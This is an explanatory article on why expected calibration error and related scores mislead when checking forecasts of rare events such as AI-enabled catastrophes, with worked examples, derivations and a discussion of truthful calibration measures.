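# Expected calibration error and the testing of rare-event risk forecasts

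## What does calibration mean for forecasts of rare events?

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a set of probability forecasts agrees with what happened. To compute it, an analyst groups the forecasts into bins, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages those gaps. Machine-learning researchers use it to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often the model is right.

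Forecasts of catastrophic risk from AI concern events that seldom happen or have never happened, such as an epidemic started with an AI system's help. A record of a thousand such forecasts may contain five positive cases, or none. The value of ECE can then depend more on where the analyst drew the bins than on how good the forecaster was. Meteorologists and statisticians have other tools for judging probabilities, such as reliability diagrams, statistical tests and scoring rules, but the small number of positive cases limits these too.

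### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

A probability forecast of a yes/no event is a number p between 0 and 1 that the forecaster states before anyone knows the outcome. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A question is a positive if its event happens, and the base rate is the share of questions that are positives.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives an example from weather forecasting, in which 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 30% probability occur in the long run. The definition is the same for rare events. If a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 0.5% probability to each of 10,000 events, about 50 of them should happen.

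Discrimination, or resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can be calibrated with no discrimination at all. Suppose it rains on three days in ten and a forecaster says 30% every evening. The forecasts match the frequency exactly, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes such base-rate forecasts as "calibrated by construction, but often lack[ing] sharpness". Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, which for a yes/no event means how close the probability is to 0 or 1.

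Stating the base rate for everyday weather takes no skill because it is in the records, but the base rate for catastrophes is often disputed. Someone who could reliably say that a certain kind of disaster has a 0.5% chance each year, rather than 0.05% or 5%, would therefore give policymakers valuable information, even with no idea which year it will happen.

### Scoring rules

Calibration does not measure discrimination. A scoring rule measures both by giving each forecast a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome, which the analyst averages over all the questions. For the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the two, (p − y)². Brier (1950) proposed it at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worried that existing schemes led forecasters to hedge by forecasting something other than what they thought would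 occur. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale. He illustrated it with ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19.

The other standard choice is the logarithmic score, which is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. When the event happens, the penalty rises slowly at first as p falls, but it has no upper limit and is infinite for a forecast of 0%.

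Both scores are proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the idea through a forecaster who believes that the event has probability q. Under a proper rule, no report has a lower expected penalty than q itself. Under a strictly proper rule, every other report has a higher one. (Some authors reverse the sign and speak of rewards.) For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. A forecaster who reports p pays (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected penalty is

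q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting q, the probability they believe.

Squaring the difference between p and y matters because the expected value of the absolute difference would be q + p(1 − 2q). For any event less likely than not, this falls as p falls, so the best report would be 0%, even when the risk is real. Counting misclassifications is no better for rare events. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, class this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. Forecasts of 0.05% and 0.5% would therefore produce the same number of errors.

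In the expected Brier score, the term q(1 − q) is the penalty that remains even if the forecaster knows the true probability. It peaks at 0.25 for a coin toss and falls to 0.004975 for an event with a probability of 0.5%. A forecaster who always says 0% about such events has an expected score of 0.005, which looks excellent on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration among the common errors of clinical research. This error is very easy to make with rare events, because nearly any small forecast will score close to zero.

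### Absolute and relative error

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5% and a forecaster says 0.05%. The absolute error of 0.45 percentage points seems small, but the forecast is too low by a factor of ten.

The Brier score penalizes absolute error. As Hoessly points out, the expected penalty for a forecast that is off by ε is exactly ε², whatever the true probability. Forecasting 0.05% when the truth is 0.5% therefore carries the same expected penalty as forecasting 49.55% when the truth is 50%, about 0.00002. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is about 0.007 for the rare event and 0.00004 for the even chance, a ratio of more than 170.

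Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, takes this as grounds for abandoning the Brier score. In his example, an event has a true probability of 10%, and one forecaster always says 0% while another always says 25%. The 0% forecaster gets the better Brier score, since 0 is nearer to 10 than 25 is. Jewson calls that forecast a disaster because it declares impossible something that happens in one trial out of ten, while the other is merely too high. He finds the same pattern with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and forecasts of zero and 1 in 400. His argument rests on intuition, as he says, and it does not refute the proof that the Brier score is proper, because the true probability would still score better than both forecasts. It does show that two strictly proper scores can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is worse, and that they are likely to do so when probabilities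 are near zero.

A more practical reason to care about ratios is that policymakers weigh a catastrophe by multiplying its probability by the loss. If a disaster would kill 2.5 million people and its true probability is 0.5% a year, the expected toll is 12,500 deaths a year. A forecast of 0.05% puts the toll at 1,250 and so leaves out nine-tenths of the risk. The same 0.45-point error would also leave out 11,250 expected deaths if the true probability were 50%, but the total would then be 1.25 million, and the error would hardly alter anyone's plans. Near zero, it can decide whether a government acts at all. For example, a precaution that removes the risk at a cost equivalent to 5,000 lives a year is worthwhile on the correct forecast but not on the mistaken one.

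*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates a 0.15% yearly probability that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. The estimate rises to 1.0% if AI systems could coach people through the laboratory work and planning and nobody added safeguards. Assuming about 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic took off, the model's expected toll rises from about 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000, so an increase of 0.85 percentage points adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. (Multiplying the central estimates directly gives higher tolls, 3,750 and 25,000, but the ratio is still about seven.)

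Experts differ among themselves by much larger factors. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity specialists and forecasters with strong track records, for the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The ends of that range are less than one percentage point apart, but the upper is 200 times the lower. In another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. That is a rise of only 1.2 percentage points, but it makes the risk five times as high. A method of checking such forecasts that cannot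 distinguish 0.3% from 1.5% would miss the increase in risk that the experts were trying to convey.

### Three forecasters and a thousand questions

An artificial example makes it possible to see what a given method can detect. There are 1,000 yes/no questions, all independent of one another, and on each the event has a true probability of 0.5%. The expected number of events is five, and in the realised record exactly five occur. (Chance alone would produce exactly five about 18% of the time.)

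Forecaster A gives probabilities very close to 0.5%, no two of them the same, such as 0.4999% and 0.5001%. Forecaster B's probabilities vary in the same way around 0.05%. Forecaster C always gives 0%. The tiny differences within A's forecasts, and within B's, carry no information about which events will happen. The example includes them because real forecasts are seldom identical, and because an analyst needs some way to order forecasts before sorting them into bins.

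| Forecaster | Typical forecast | Events implied over 1,000 questions | Events that occurred | Average forecast minus observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 5 | 5 | about 0 |
| B | 0.05% | 0.5 | 5 | −0.45 points |
| C | 0% | 0 | 5 | −0.5 points |

A is right, B understates the risk tenfold, and C says there is none. None of them can show discrimination, because every question carries the same risk. Real questions about AI risk are harder to analyze than this example because they are seldom independent and nobody can observe their true probabilities. Hoessly makes the second point about patients, noting that a doctor sees whether a patient became ill but never that patient's risk beforehand.

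### From one event to a set of forecasts

The analyst therefore has to work from outcomes, and a single outcome settles very little. Suppose the event in one of the thousand questions happens, after A had given it 0.5% and B 0.05%. This is evidence for A's forecast over B's, but B never said the event could not happen, and a forecaster whose 0.05% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will see such an event once in every 2,000 questions on average. If the event doesn't happen, that is what both forecasters expected. Training slides from ECMWF (2007), the European weather forecasting centre, state that an individual probability forecast is neither completely correct nor completely incorrect unless it is exactly 0% or exactly 100%. C's forecast of 0% is therefore an exception, and one positive is enough to refute it. Slides by UCAR (2018), an American consortium for atmospheric research, add that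 rare events need more data than common ones.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) takes overall calibration as the most basic requirement for a set of forecasts. Over a long run of N questions, the share of events that occur, (y₁ + … + y_N)/N, should be close to the average forecast, (p₁ + … + p_N)/N. Medical statisticians call the difference between the two averages calibration in the large. The criterion makes no use of "true" probabilities, whose existence Dawid doubts. His 1982 theorem gives forecasters a strong reason to accept this criterion. A forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who learns each outcome in turn must assign probability 1 to the gap between the two averages shrinking to zero as the forecasts accumulate. A gap that persists is therefore an event to which the forecaster assigned probability zero.

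Dawid calls overall calibration a minimal "sanity check". Where it rains half the time, a forecaster who always says 50% passes it, and so does one who says 0% or 100% and is never wrong. He therefore tightens the requirement in steps. First, the average forecast should also match the observed frequency among questions that received roughly the same forecast. Next, the two should match within any subset chosen without regard to the outcomes, such as every second day. Finally, they should match within subsets chosen using everything the forecaster knew at the time. Each step divides the record into smaller subsets, and in the example a subset of 100 questions would contain half an event on average.

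In the full record A passes the check, while B and C fall short by 0.45 and 0.5 points. The theorem gives no threshold for how large a shortfall should count as failure, because it describes the limit as the number of forecasts grows without bound, and this record has only a thousand questions and five events. A good result also doesn't show that any one forecast was sound. Dawid notes that even under his strictest requirement, one could typically change the forecasts for a finite number of cases in an endless sequence without affecting its calibration. The result applies only to the whole set, and a single outcome cannot confirm or refute a forecast strictly between 0 and 1.

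## What do the bins in expected calibration error do when almost every answer is no?

Dawid's overall check compares the average forecast with the observed frequency, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A forecaster who gives 10% to events with a true probability of 20%, and 20% to equally many events with a true probability of 10%, passes the check. Expected calibration error makes the same comparison within each bin of similar forecasts, so it would detect these errors if the 10% and 20% forecasts fell in different bins.

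### The formula and its history

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015) proposed ECE in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, where they needed a way to compare methods of correcting a classifier's probabilities. For N forecasts in M bins, the formula is

ECE = (n₁/N)·|ȳ₁ − p̄₁| + (n₂/N)·|ȳ₂ − p̄₂| + … + (n_M/N)·|ȳ_M − p̄_M|

where n_m is the number of forecasts in bin m, p̄_m is their average, and ȳ_m is the share of those questions on which the event happened. The original experiments used ten bins. As Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, the description left it unclear where the bins should go, and researchers have since used two conventions.

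Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 100% into M intervals of the same length, so one bin may hold thousands of forecasts while another holds none. Equal-mass bins divide the sorted forecasts into M groups of the same size, which makes the bins narrow wherever forecasts are crowded together. The same formula applies to both. The vertical bars drop the sign of each gap, and n_m/N weights the gap by the bin's share of the forecasts.

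ECE became a standard measure in machine learning after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used it with equal-width bins. The paper found that a modern 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an older 5-layer one but far too confident. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) described fifteen equal-width bins as the most popular way to measure calibration error. Guo and colleagues binned the classifier's confidence in its own answer, so a 0.5% forecast of an event would count as a "no" with 99.5% confidence. It would go into the top bin instead of the bottom one, but the gap between forecast and observed frequency would be the same size.

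The binned formula only estimates the true calibration error, which *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines as the average distance between a forecast and the true frequency of the event among all cases that receive that forecast. In the thousand-question example, the true error is practically zero for A (who says about 0.5%), 0.45 percentage points for B (0.05%) and 0.5 points for C (0%). *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why the estimate can differ from the true error. Binning bias comes from treating different forecasts as if they were the same, and statistical bias comes from having a limited number of outcomes. With rare events, binning bias is severe when the bins are wide, and statistical bias is severe when they are narrow.

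### When one bin holds every forecast

With ten equal-width bins, every forecast below 10% goes into the lowest bin. All the forecasts from A, B and C fall there, as would those of most of the experts who put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at a fraction of a percent. (Read literally, Guo and colleagues' first interval excludes a forecast of exactly 0%, so the analyst has to extend it to include C.) Because the other nine bins are empty, ECE equals the absolute difference between the average forecast and the base rate. On the record with five events, A scores 0%, B 0.45% and C 0.5%.

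The order is right, but a single bin lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, which ECE was meant to prevent. Suppose that half of the thousand questions carry a risk of 0.1% and the other half 0.9%, and a fourth forecaster swaps the two. Every forecast is wrong by a factor of nine, but the average forecast is still 0.5% and five events are still expected, so on a record with five events the ECE is zero. Two equal-mass bins would separate the halves and show a gap of about 0.8 points in each. An appendix to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* gives code for a more extreme case, in which overconfident and underconfident predictions share a bin and a severely miscalibrated model gets an ECE of 0.003.

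The same thing happens with real data. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, trained five kinds of classifier on data sets in which one answer was much rarer than the other. On one, about the ages of abalone, most predictions fell into a single equal-width bin, and a random forest had the lowest ECE. With equal-mass bins, a neural network did. The neural network also did best on the paper's test-based measure, which flagged 4% of its predictions and 34% of the random forest's. A forecaster who always states the base rate also does very well when one bin holds everything. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) warns that such measures can therefore mislead when one class is much more common than the other.

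ECE measures absolute error, as the Brier score does, which is another difficulty when events are rare. Matsubara and colleagues point out that, by this measure, a forecast of 0.01% for an event with a frequency of 1% is slightly better than a forecast of 49% for an event with a frequency of 50%. B's tenfold understatement gives an ECE of 0.45%, which would look excellent to anyone used to image classifiers. Nixon and colleagues measured an ECE of 6.7% for a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, before any correction.

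Matsubara and colleagues also tested this with simulated data. They trained a model on data in which 1% of cases were positive, then tested it on 6,000 cases with no positives. The model's predicted probabilities implied about 60 positives, yet its ECE was 0.94%. A second model, trained and tested on evenly balanced data, was well calibrated but had a higher ECE of 1.38%.

### Why noise looks like miscalibration

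Equal-mass bins avoid the crowding. With ten bins, each holds 100 of the thousand forecasts and should contain half an event on average. An observed frequency based on so few events is very noisy, and ECE counts the noise as error.

The cause is the absolute value. In a calibrated forecaster's record, chance makes the observed frequency sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the forecast, and over many records these differences average out to zero. Once the analyst drops the signs, they can only add up. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) call this folding bias in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, because taking absolute values folds the distribution of the estimated gap over at zero. In their illustration, a true gap of 0.010 produces an average estimate of 0.025. A gap of 0.045 produces 0.047, since noise seldom carries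 so large a gap across zero. If the estimate is normally distributed around the true gap e with standard error σ, its average absolute value is

σ·√(2/π)·exp(−e²/2σ²) + e·[2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When e is zero, this comes to about 0.8σ, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected error of four-fifths of the standard error. With all thousand questions in one bin, A's standard error is 0.22 points and its expected ECE is 0.18%. A scored zero on the record above only because exactly five events happened.

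The standard error σ grows as bins hold fewer forecasts. A bin with a tenth as many forecasts has a σ about 3.2 times as large, and the apparent miscalibration grows with it. More data will not help if the analyst uses it to add more bins. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* for a version of ECE that weights bins by their width. If the bins become narrower while the number of forecasts in each stays bounded, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected ECE does not approach zero, however long the record grows. They call the level where it stops falling a "noise floor".

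### Bins that expect less than one event

When a bin is expected to contain less than one event, the expected ECE has a simple, exact form. Suppose a bin has n questions, each with a true probability p, and a calibrated forecaster says p on all of them. If K events happen, the gap is K/n − p. Since np is below 1, even a single event makes the observed frequency 1/n, which is above p. The gap is therefore negative only when K is zero, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ and gives a gap of −p.

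Because the forecaster is calibrated, the average gap is zero. The negative part contributes −p(1 − p)ⁿ to that average, so the positive part must contribute +p(1 − p)ⁿ. Dropping the signs turns the difference between the two parts into a sum:

expected ECE = 2p(1 − p)ⁿ.

The same argument works for a forecaster who says f when the truth is p, as long as f is below 1/n. The average gap is now p − f, and changing the sign of the negative part adds 2f(1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

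expected ECE = p − f + 2f(1 − p)ⁿ.

For C, f is zero, so the result is p for any n. C's gaps are never negative, so taking absolute values doesn't change them and none cancel out. Its ECE therefore always equals the base rate. The next table applies these formulas to the three forecasters. The one-bin figure for A requires the full binomial distribution because the expected number of events in that bin is five, and the actual number differs from five by 1.75 on average.

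| Equal-mass bins | Questions per bin | Expected events per bin | Chance that a bin has no event | A (says 0.5%) | B (says 0.05%) | C (says 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.18% | 0.45% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.61% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.95% | 0.55% | 0.50% |

Every row uses the same forecasts and outcomes. With one bin, A has the lowest expected error and C the highest. With ten or a hundred bins, the order reverses, and C, the forecaster who denies that the risk exists, gets the best score.

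A falls behind both B and C when a bin is more likely than not to contain no event, which happens when (1 − p)ⁿ is above one half. For p = 0.5%, that means bins of 138 questions or fewer. With seven equal-mass bins, A is still narrowly ahead, with an expected error of 0.49% against C's 0.5%. With eight, A's expected error rises to 0.53%. In most of the smaller bins the observed frequency is zero, so A's 0.5% looks too high and C's 0% looks exactly right. The rare bin that does contain an event has a high observed frequency, which raises every forecaster's error by nearly the same amount. This gives forecasters a reason to report lower probabilities than they believe.

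These figures are averages over all the records that chance might produce, but the single record with five events gives similar results. Suppose there are ten equal-mass bins and the five events fall into different ones. A's gap is 0.5 points in the five bins without events and also in the other five, where the observed frequency is 1%, so its ECE is 0.5%. B's gaps are 0.05 and 0.95 points and C's are 0 and 1, which also average 0.5, so all three forecasters tie. If two events share a bin, six bins have no events, and A's ECE rises to 0.6%, while B's is 0.51% and C's stays at 0.5%. The five events fall into five different bins about three times in ten, and in every other arrangement A comes last.

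*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a version of the measure that squares the gaps, the statistical bias becomes negligible when there are few bins relative to the number of cases. When events are rare, the analyst has to count the positives, so ten bins may be too many even for a thousand forecasts. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (2026) reports that using more bins on medical data revealed local errors but made the estimates less stable, particularly for uncommon conditions.

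### What biased estimates did to comparisons of models

Nobody can observe the true calibration error of a real forecaster, so Roelofs and colleagues measured ECE's bias by simulation. They fitted a smooth distribution to an image classifier's confidence scores, drew samples of 200 predictions from it, and generated outcomes with exactly the stated probabilities. They computed ECE with fifteen equal-width bins on a million such samples, and it was consistently large even though the model's true calibration error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because any departure from zero counts as error.

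They then tested whether this changes decisions by using ECE to choose between three methods of correcting the probabilities of each of ten image classifiers. They compared each choice with the one given by a fitted estimate of the true error. The usual ECE led to the same choice for 3 of the 10 classifiers, while an alternative they call the monotonic-sweep calibration error did so for 7. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) had already found that changing the number of bins could reverse a trend across a family of image classifiers.

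The monotonic sweep chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with one bin, then tries two equal-mass bins, then three, and so on, keeping the last number before any bin has a lower observed frequency than the bin before it. The reasoning is that events given higher probabilities should happen more often, so a drop is probably noise.

This helps on the record of five events. The tiny differences between A's forecasts carry no information, so the events are as likely to lie mostly among its lower forecasts as among its higher ones, and the sweep stops at a single bin half the time. When it does, it gives 0% for A, 0.45% for B and 0.5% for C. But a single bin also lets opposite errors cancel. The fourth forecaster, who mixed up the 0.1% and 0.9% risks, would usually get a perfect score, because most of the events would fall among the lower forecasts and stop the sweep at one bin.

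Roelofs and colleagues also found limits to the sweep on much larger samples. When forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the sweep needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a miscalibration of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500 cases, it could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. Those thresholds do not apply directly to forecasts near zero, where outcomes vary less, but an error of 2 points is four times the base rate in the example.

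### Testing each forecast against its bin

Matsubara and colleagues address the problem of scale by replacing the size of the gap with a statistical test. For each forecast in a bin, a binomial test checks whether the bin's outcomes would be surprising if the forecast were the true probability. Their test-based calibration error (TCE) is the percentage of forecasts that the test rejects, so it runs from 0 to 100% for common and rare events alike. In the simulation where the model predicted 1% positives and none occurred, TCE was 95.5%, against 3.4% when positives occurred at the predicted rate.

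Those tests had about 60 expected events to work with. With five, TCE depends on the bins much as ECE does. Suppose again that the five events fall into different bins and that the test rejects at the 5% level:

- With one bin, five events are unsurprising under A's forecasts and very surprising under B's, which imply half an event. C's forecasts rule out any event. TCE is 0% for A and 100% for B and C.
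- With ten bins, the test rejects B and C only in the five bins that contain an event, so both have a TCE of 50%. A stays at 0%.
- With a hundred bins, even A fails wherever an event occurs, because the chance of any event among ten questions at 0.5% is only 4.9%. All three forecasters have a TCE of 5%.

TCE never ranks A last in these cases, which makes it safer than ECE. But it can't distinguish an understated risk from a denied one, and with small enough bins it can't distinguish either from the truth. Matsubara and colleagues use an algorithm that puts between a twentieth and a fifth of the data in each bin. For this record, that is 50 to 200 questions, so the expected number of events in each bin is at most one.

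### Subtracting the folding bias

Sadatsafavi and colleagues keep the absolute gap but try to remove the upward bias that comes from taking the absolute value of a noisy estimate. They work with the integrated calibration index (ICI), a relative of ECE used in medicine, which replaces the bins with a smooth curve and averages the distance between the curve and the forecasts. Each of their corrections requires only the curve and its standard error at each point.

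The plug-in method treats the observed gap as the true one, uses the formula above to calculate how much folding would add to it in a repeat of the study, and subtracts that amount. This tends to correct too little when the true gap is near zero, because the observed gap is then usually larger and the formula gives a smaller bias for larger gaps. The inversion method solves the formula for the true gap that would produce the observed one on average. No true gap produces an average below the noise floor of 0.8σ, so the method returns zero when the observed gap is smaller than that. The analyst can apply either method to each point separately or to the whole curve. When applied to the whole curve, inversion shrinks it by a single factor.

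The corrections were tested on data from GUSTO-I, a trial with 40,830 heart-attack patients, of whom 2,851 (7.0%) died within 30 days. A model was fitted to 8,830 patients and checked on samples of different sizes from the other 32,000, and the procedure was repeated 100 times. The model was well calibrated, with an average ICI of 0.44% on the full 32,000. On samples of 500 patients the average was 1.30%, slightly above the 1.20% that a perfect model would have from noise alone. Global inversion reduced it to 0.67%. A deliberately poor model, fitted to only 500 patients, had an ICI of 1.94% on small samples, which the correction reduced to 1.44%. On the full set its ICI was 1.59% before correction and 1.58% after.

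The results also show that comparing uncorrected scores can mislead when forecasters have answered different numbers of questions. If two people are equally well calibrated, the one who answered fewer questions will look worse.

Even the smallest GUSTO-I samples contained about 35 deaths. A record with a base rate of 0.5% would need 7,000 questions to contain as many events. With only five events, the corrections can overstate the noise, because they assume that the estimated gap is roughly normally distributed. That assumption is reasonable for A with one bin, where the normal formula and the exact calculation both give 0.18%. With a hundred bins, the normal formula gives a noise floor of 1.8%, nearly twice the exact figure of 0.95%, and a correction that large could also remove real errors.

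The standard error is also a problem, because an analyst who estimates it from the outcomes will get zero for a bin without events, as though the frequency there were known perfectly. Suppose there are ten bins, five of which contain one event each, and the analyst applies the inversion bin by bin. The correction reduces A's gaps to zero in the bins with an event, because those gaps are below the noise floor, but it doesn't change the gaps in the five bins without events. A's corrected ECE is therefore 0.25% when the true value is zero. An analyst who uses smooth curves avoids the hard edges of bins, but still has to estimate the standard errors from the same five events.

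### Estimates without bins

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues object that the choice of bins lets an analyst "fudge results (whether purposefully or unintentionally)", so they use none. They sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and keep a running total of outcome minus forecast, divided by the number of forecasts. If the forecaster is calibrated, this total fluctuates around zero. Their measure is the total's greatest distance from zero.

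For A, the large-sample theory gives an average of about 0.28%. B's running total ends at 0.45% on the record with five events, and C's at 0.5%, so the measure usually puts the three in the right order. It also detects the fourth forecaster, whose total should climb to about 0.4% halfway through the list before falling back. The measure doesn't require choosing a number of bins, but its scale is still absolute, so a tenfold understatement scores less than half a percentage point.

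Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) give another explanation for the problems with ECE in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*. They prove that computing ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the outcomes, with one free height per bin, and then measuring how far the forecasts lie from it. The analyst uses the same data for both steps, so the curve overfits the noise. They suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, fitting the curve on one part of the record and checking the fit on another.

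Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) take the separation further in *V-ECE*. They split the record into five parts and use four to train a recalibrator, a function that corrects forecasts. For each question in the fifth part, they use only the direction of the correction, setting s to +1 if the recalibrator raises the forecast and −1 if it lowers it. They average s·(y − p) over those questions, where y is the outcome and p the original forecast, and repeat the process until each part has been held out once.

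If every direction is right, this average estimates the true calibration error. A wrong direction can only lower its expected value, so on average V-ECE does not exceed the true error, and noise no longer inflates it. There is also a proof that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting.

In a comparison with 16 other estimators on 176 yes/no classifiers, V-ECE recovered a median of 84% of the true absolute error, which was known because the outcomes were artificial. Its variants overestimated the error in 13 to 34% of trials, while most estimators that fit and measure on the same data did so in 69 to 98%. But for absolute error, V-ECE was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using fifteen equal-mass bins, and the older kind of estimator was better at ranking models from best to worst calibrated.

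V-ECE can give a sensible estimate with five events if the recalibrator is simple enough, such as one that replaces every forecast with the event frequency in the four training parts. Unless all five events land in the same part, that frequency is always above B's 0.05% and C's 0%, so the estimates are 0.45% for B and 0.5% for C. For A, the training parts give no information about the direction of error in the remaining part, so the estimate averages zero over many records before applying the paper's rule of raising negative results to zero.

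An estimate from a single record can still be misleading by chance. With eight events instead of five, A's estimate would be 0.3%. The paper's default recalibrator is also much more elaborate than a single frequency. It grows decision trees and decides when to stop by checking them on eight subsets of the training data. Each training part would contain about four events here, so at least half of its subsets would have none. The benchmark's test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases and a median true error of 1.2 points, more than twice C's error from forecasting zero risk.

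## Can a forecaster improve its calibration error by misreporting?

With ten equal-mass bins, a forecaster who believed the risk was 0.5% could expect a lower ECE by reporting 0%, as C does. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the systematic study of this problem. A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them.

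### Truthfulness, completeness and soundness

Truthfulness alone does not make a measure useful, since, as Haghtalab and colleagues note, a measure that is zero for every forecaster is perfectly truthful. A useful measure should also be complete, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's expected error shrinks to zero as the record grows, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's does not.

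The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because it measures overall forecast quality, not just calibration. A forecaster who correctly says 0.5% every time has an expected score of 0.004975, however many questions there are. ECE is complete and sound if the number of bins grows slowly enough with the data, but it is not truthful. Completeness and soundness describe what happens as the record grows without limit, so they guarantee nothing about a record with five events.

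### A constant forecast that beats the truth

The incentive to misreport does not depend on events being rare. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) give an example in which each question's true probability is a random number between 1/3 and 2/3, and ECE groups only identical forecasts. An honest forecaster reports the true probabilities, no two of which are equal, so each question has its own bin with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. The forecast differs from the observed frequency by at least 1/3 in every bin, and the expected ECE is about 48%.

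Another forecaster ignores its information and always says 50%. All its forecasts fall in one bin, and with 1,000 questions its expected ECE is about 1.3%. Even a forecaster that always says 51%, and is therefore miscalibrated, has a much lower expected ECE than the honest forecaster.

Wider bins reduce the difference but don't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that the noise is about √m times as large for honest forecasts spread over m bins as for a constant forecast, which still uses one bin. Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing a set of forecasts with their average never raises ECE, whatever the outcomes. A forecaster can therefore look better calibrated by withholding what it knows about individual questions.

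### Squaring the error in each bin

The repair is simple. In each bin, add up forecast minus outcome over all the questions and call the total S. Then square the totals, add them, and divide by the square of the number of forecasts:

repaired error = (S₁² + S₂² + … + S_M²)/N².

The bins may depend on the forecasts, and even on chance, but not on the outcomes.

To see why this is truthful, suppose that the outcomes are independent and that question i has true probability pᵢ, forecast fᵢ and outcome yᵢ. Within a bin,

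S = Σ(fᵢ − pᵢ) − Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ).

The first sum is the forecaster's bias, which is not random. The second is luck. It averages zero, and its variance is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), because the variances of independent outcomes add up. When S is squared and averaged over all possible outcomes, the cross term disappears:

expected S² = [Σ(fᵢ − pᵢ)]² + Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Adding up the bins and dividing by N² gives

expected error = (sum of the squared biases)/N² + (sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all questions)/N².

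The second term does not depend on how the questions are grouped, so the forecaster cannot affect it. The first term is never negative and is zero for honest forecasts, so no other report can do better on average. The second term is also at most 1/(4N), which makes the measure complete.

Ordinary ECE fails because the average absolute value of the noise does not add up across questions in this way. The conventional squared version fails because it divides each S² by the number of forecasts in the bin. A bin of ten forecasts therefore contributes as much noise as a bin of a thousand, and a forecaster can reduce the total noise by putting its forecasts into fewer bins. Squaring is enough with equal-mass bins, which prevent this.

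The proof assumes that outcomes are independent, but the outcomes of AI risk questions often aren't. If ten questions all depend on the same accident, they add 100p(1 − p) to the variance when they share a bin, but only 10p(1 − p) when they are all in different bins. A forecaster could then lower its expected error by giving the ten questions slightly different probabilities.

### The three forecasters again

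Suppose the analyst assigns the thousand questions to bins by question number, with the first hundred in the first bin and so on, so that A, B and C all have the same bins. The next table shows the expected value of the repaired error in millionths.

| Bins | A (says 0.5%) | B (says 0.05%) | C (says 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.98 | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 4.98 | 7.00 | 7.48 |
| 100 | 4.98 | 5.18 | 5.23 |

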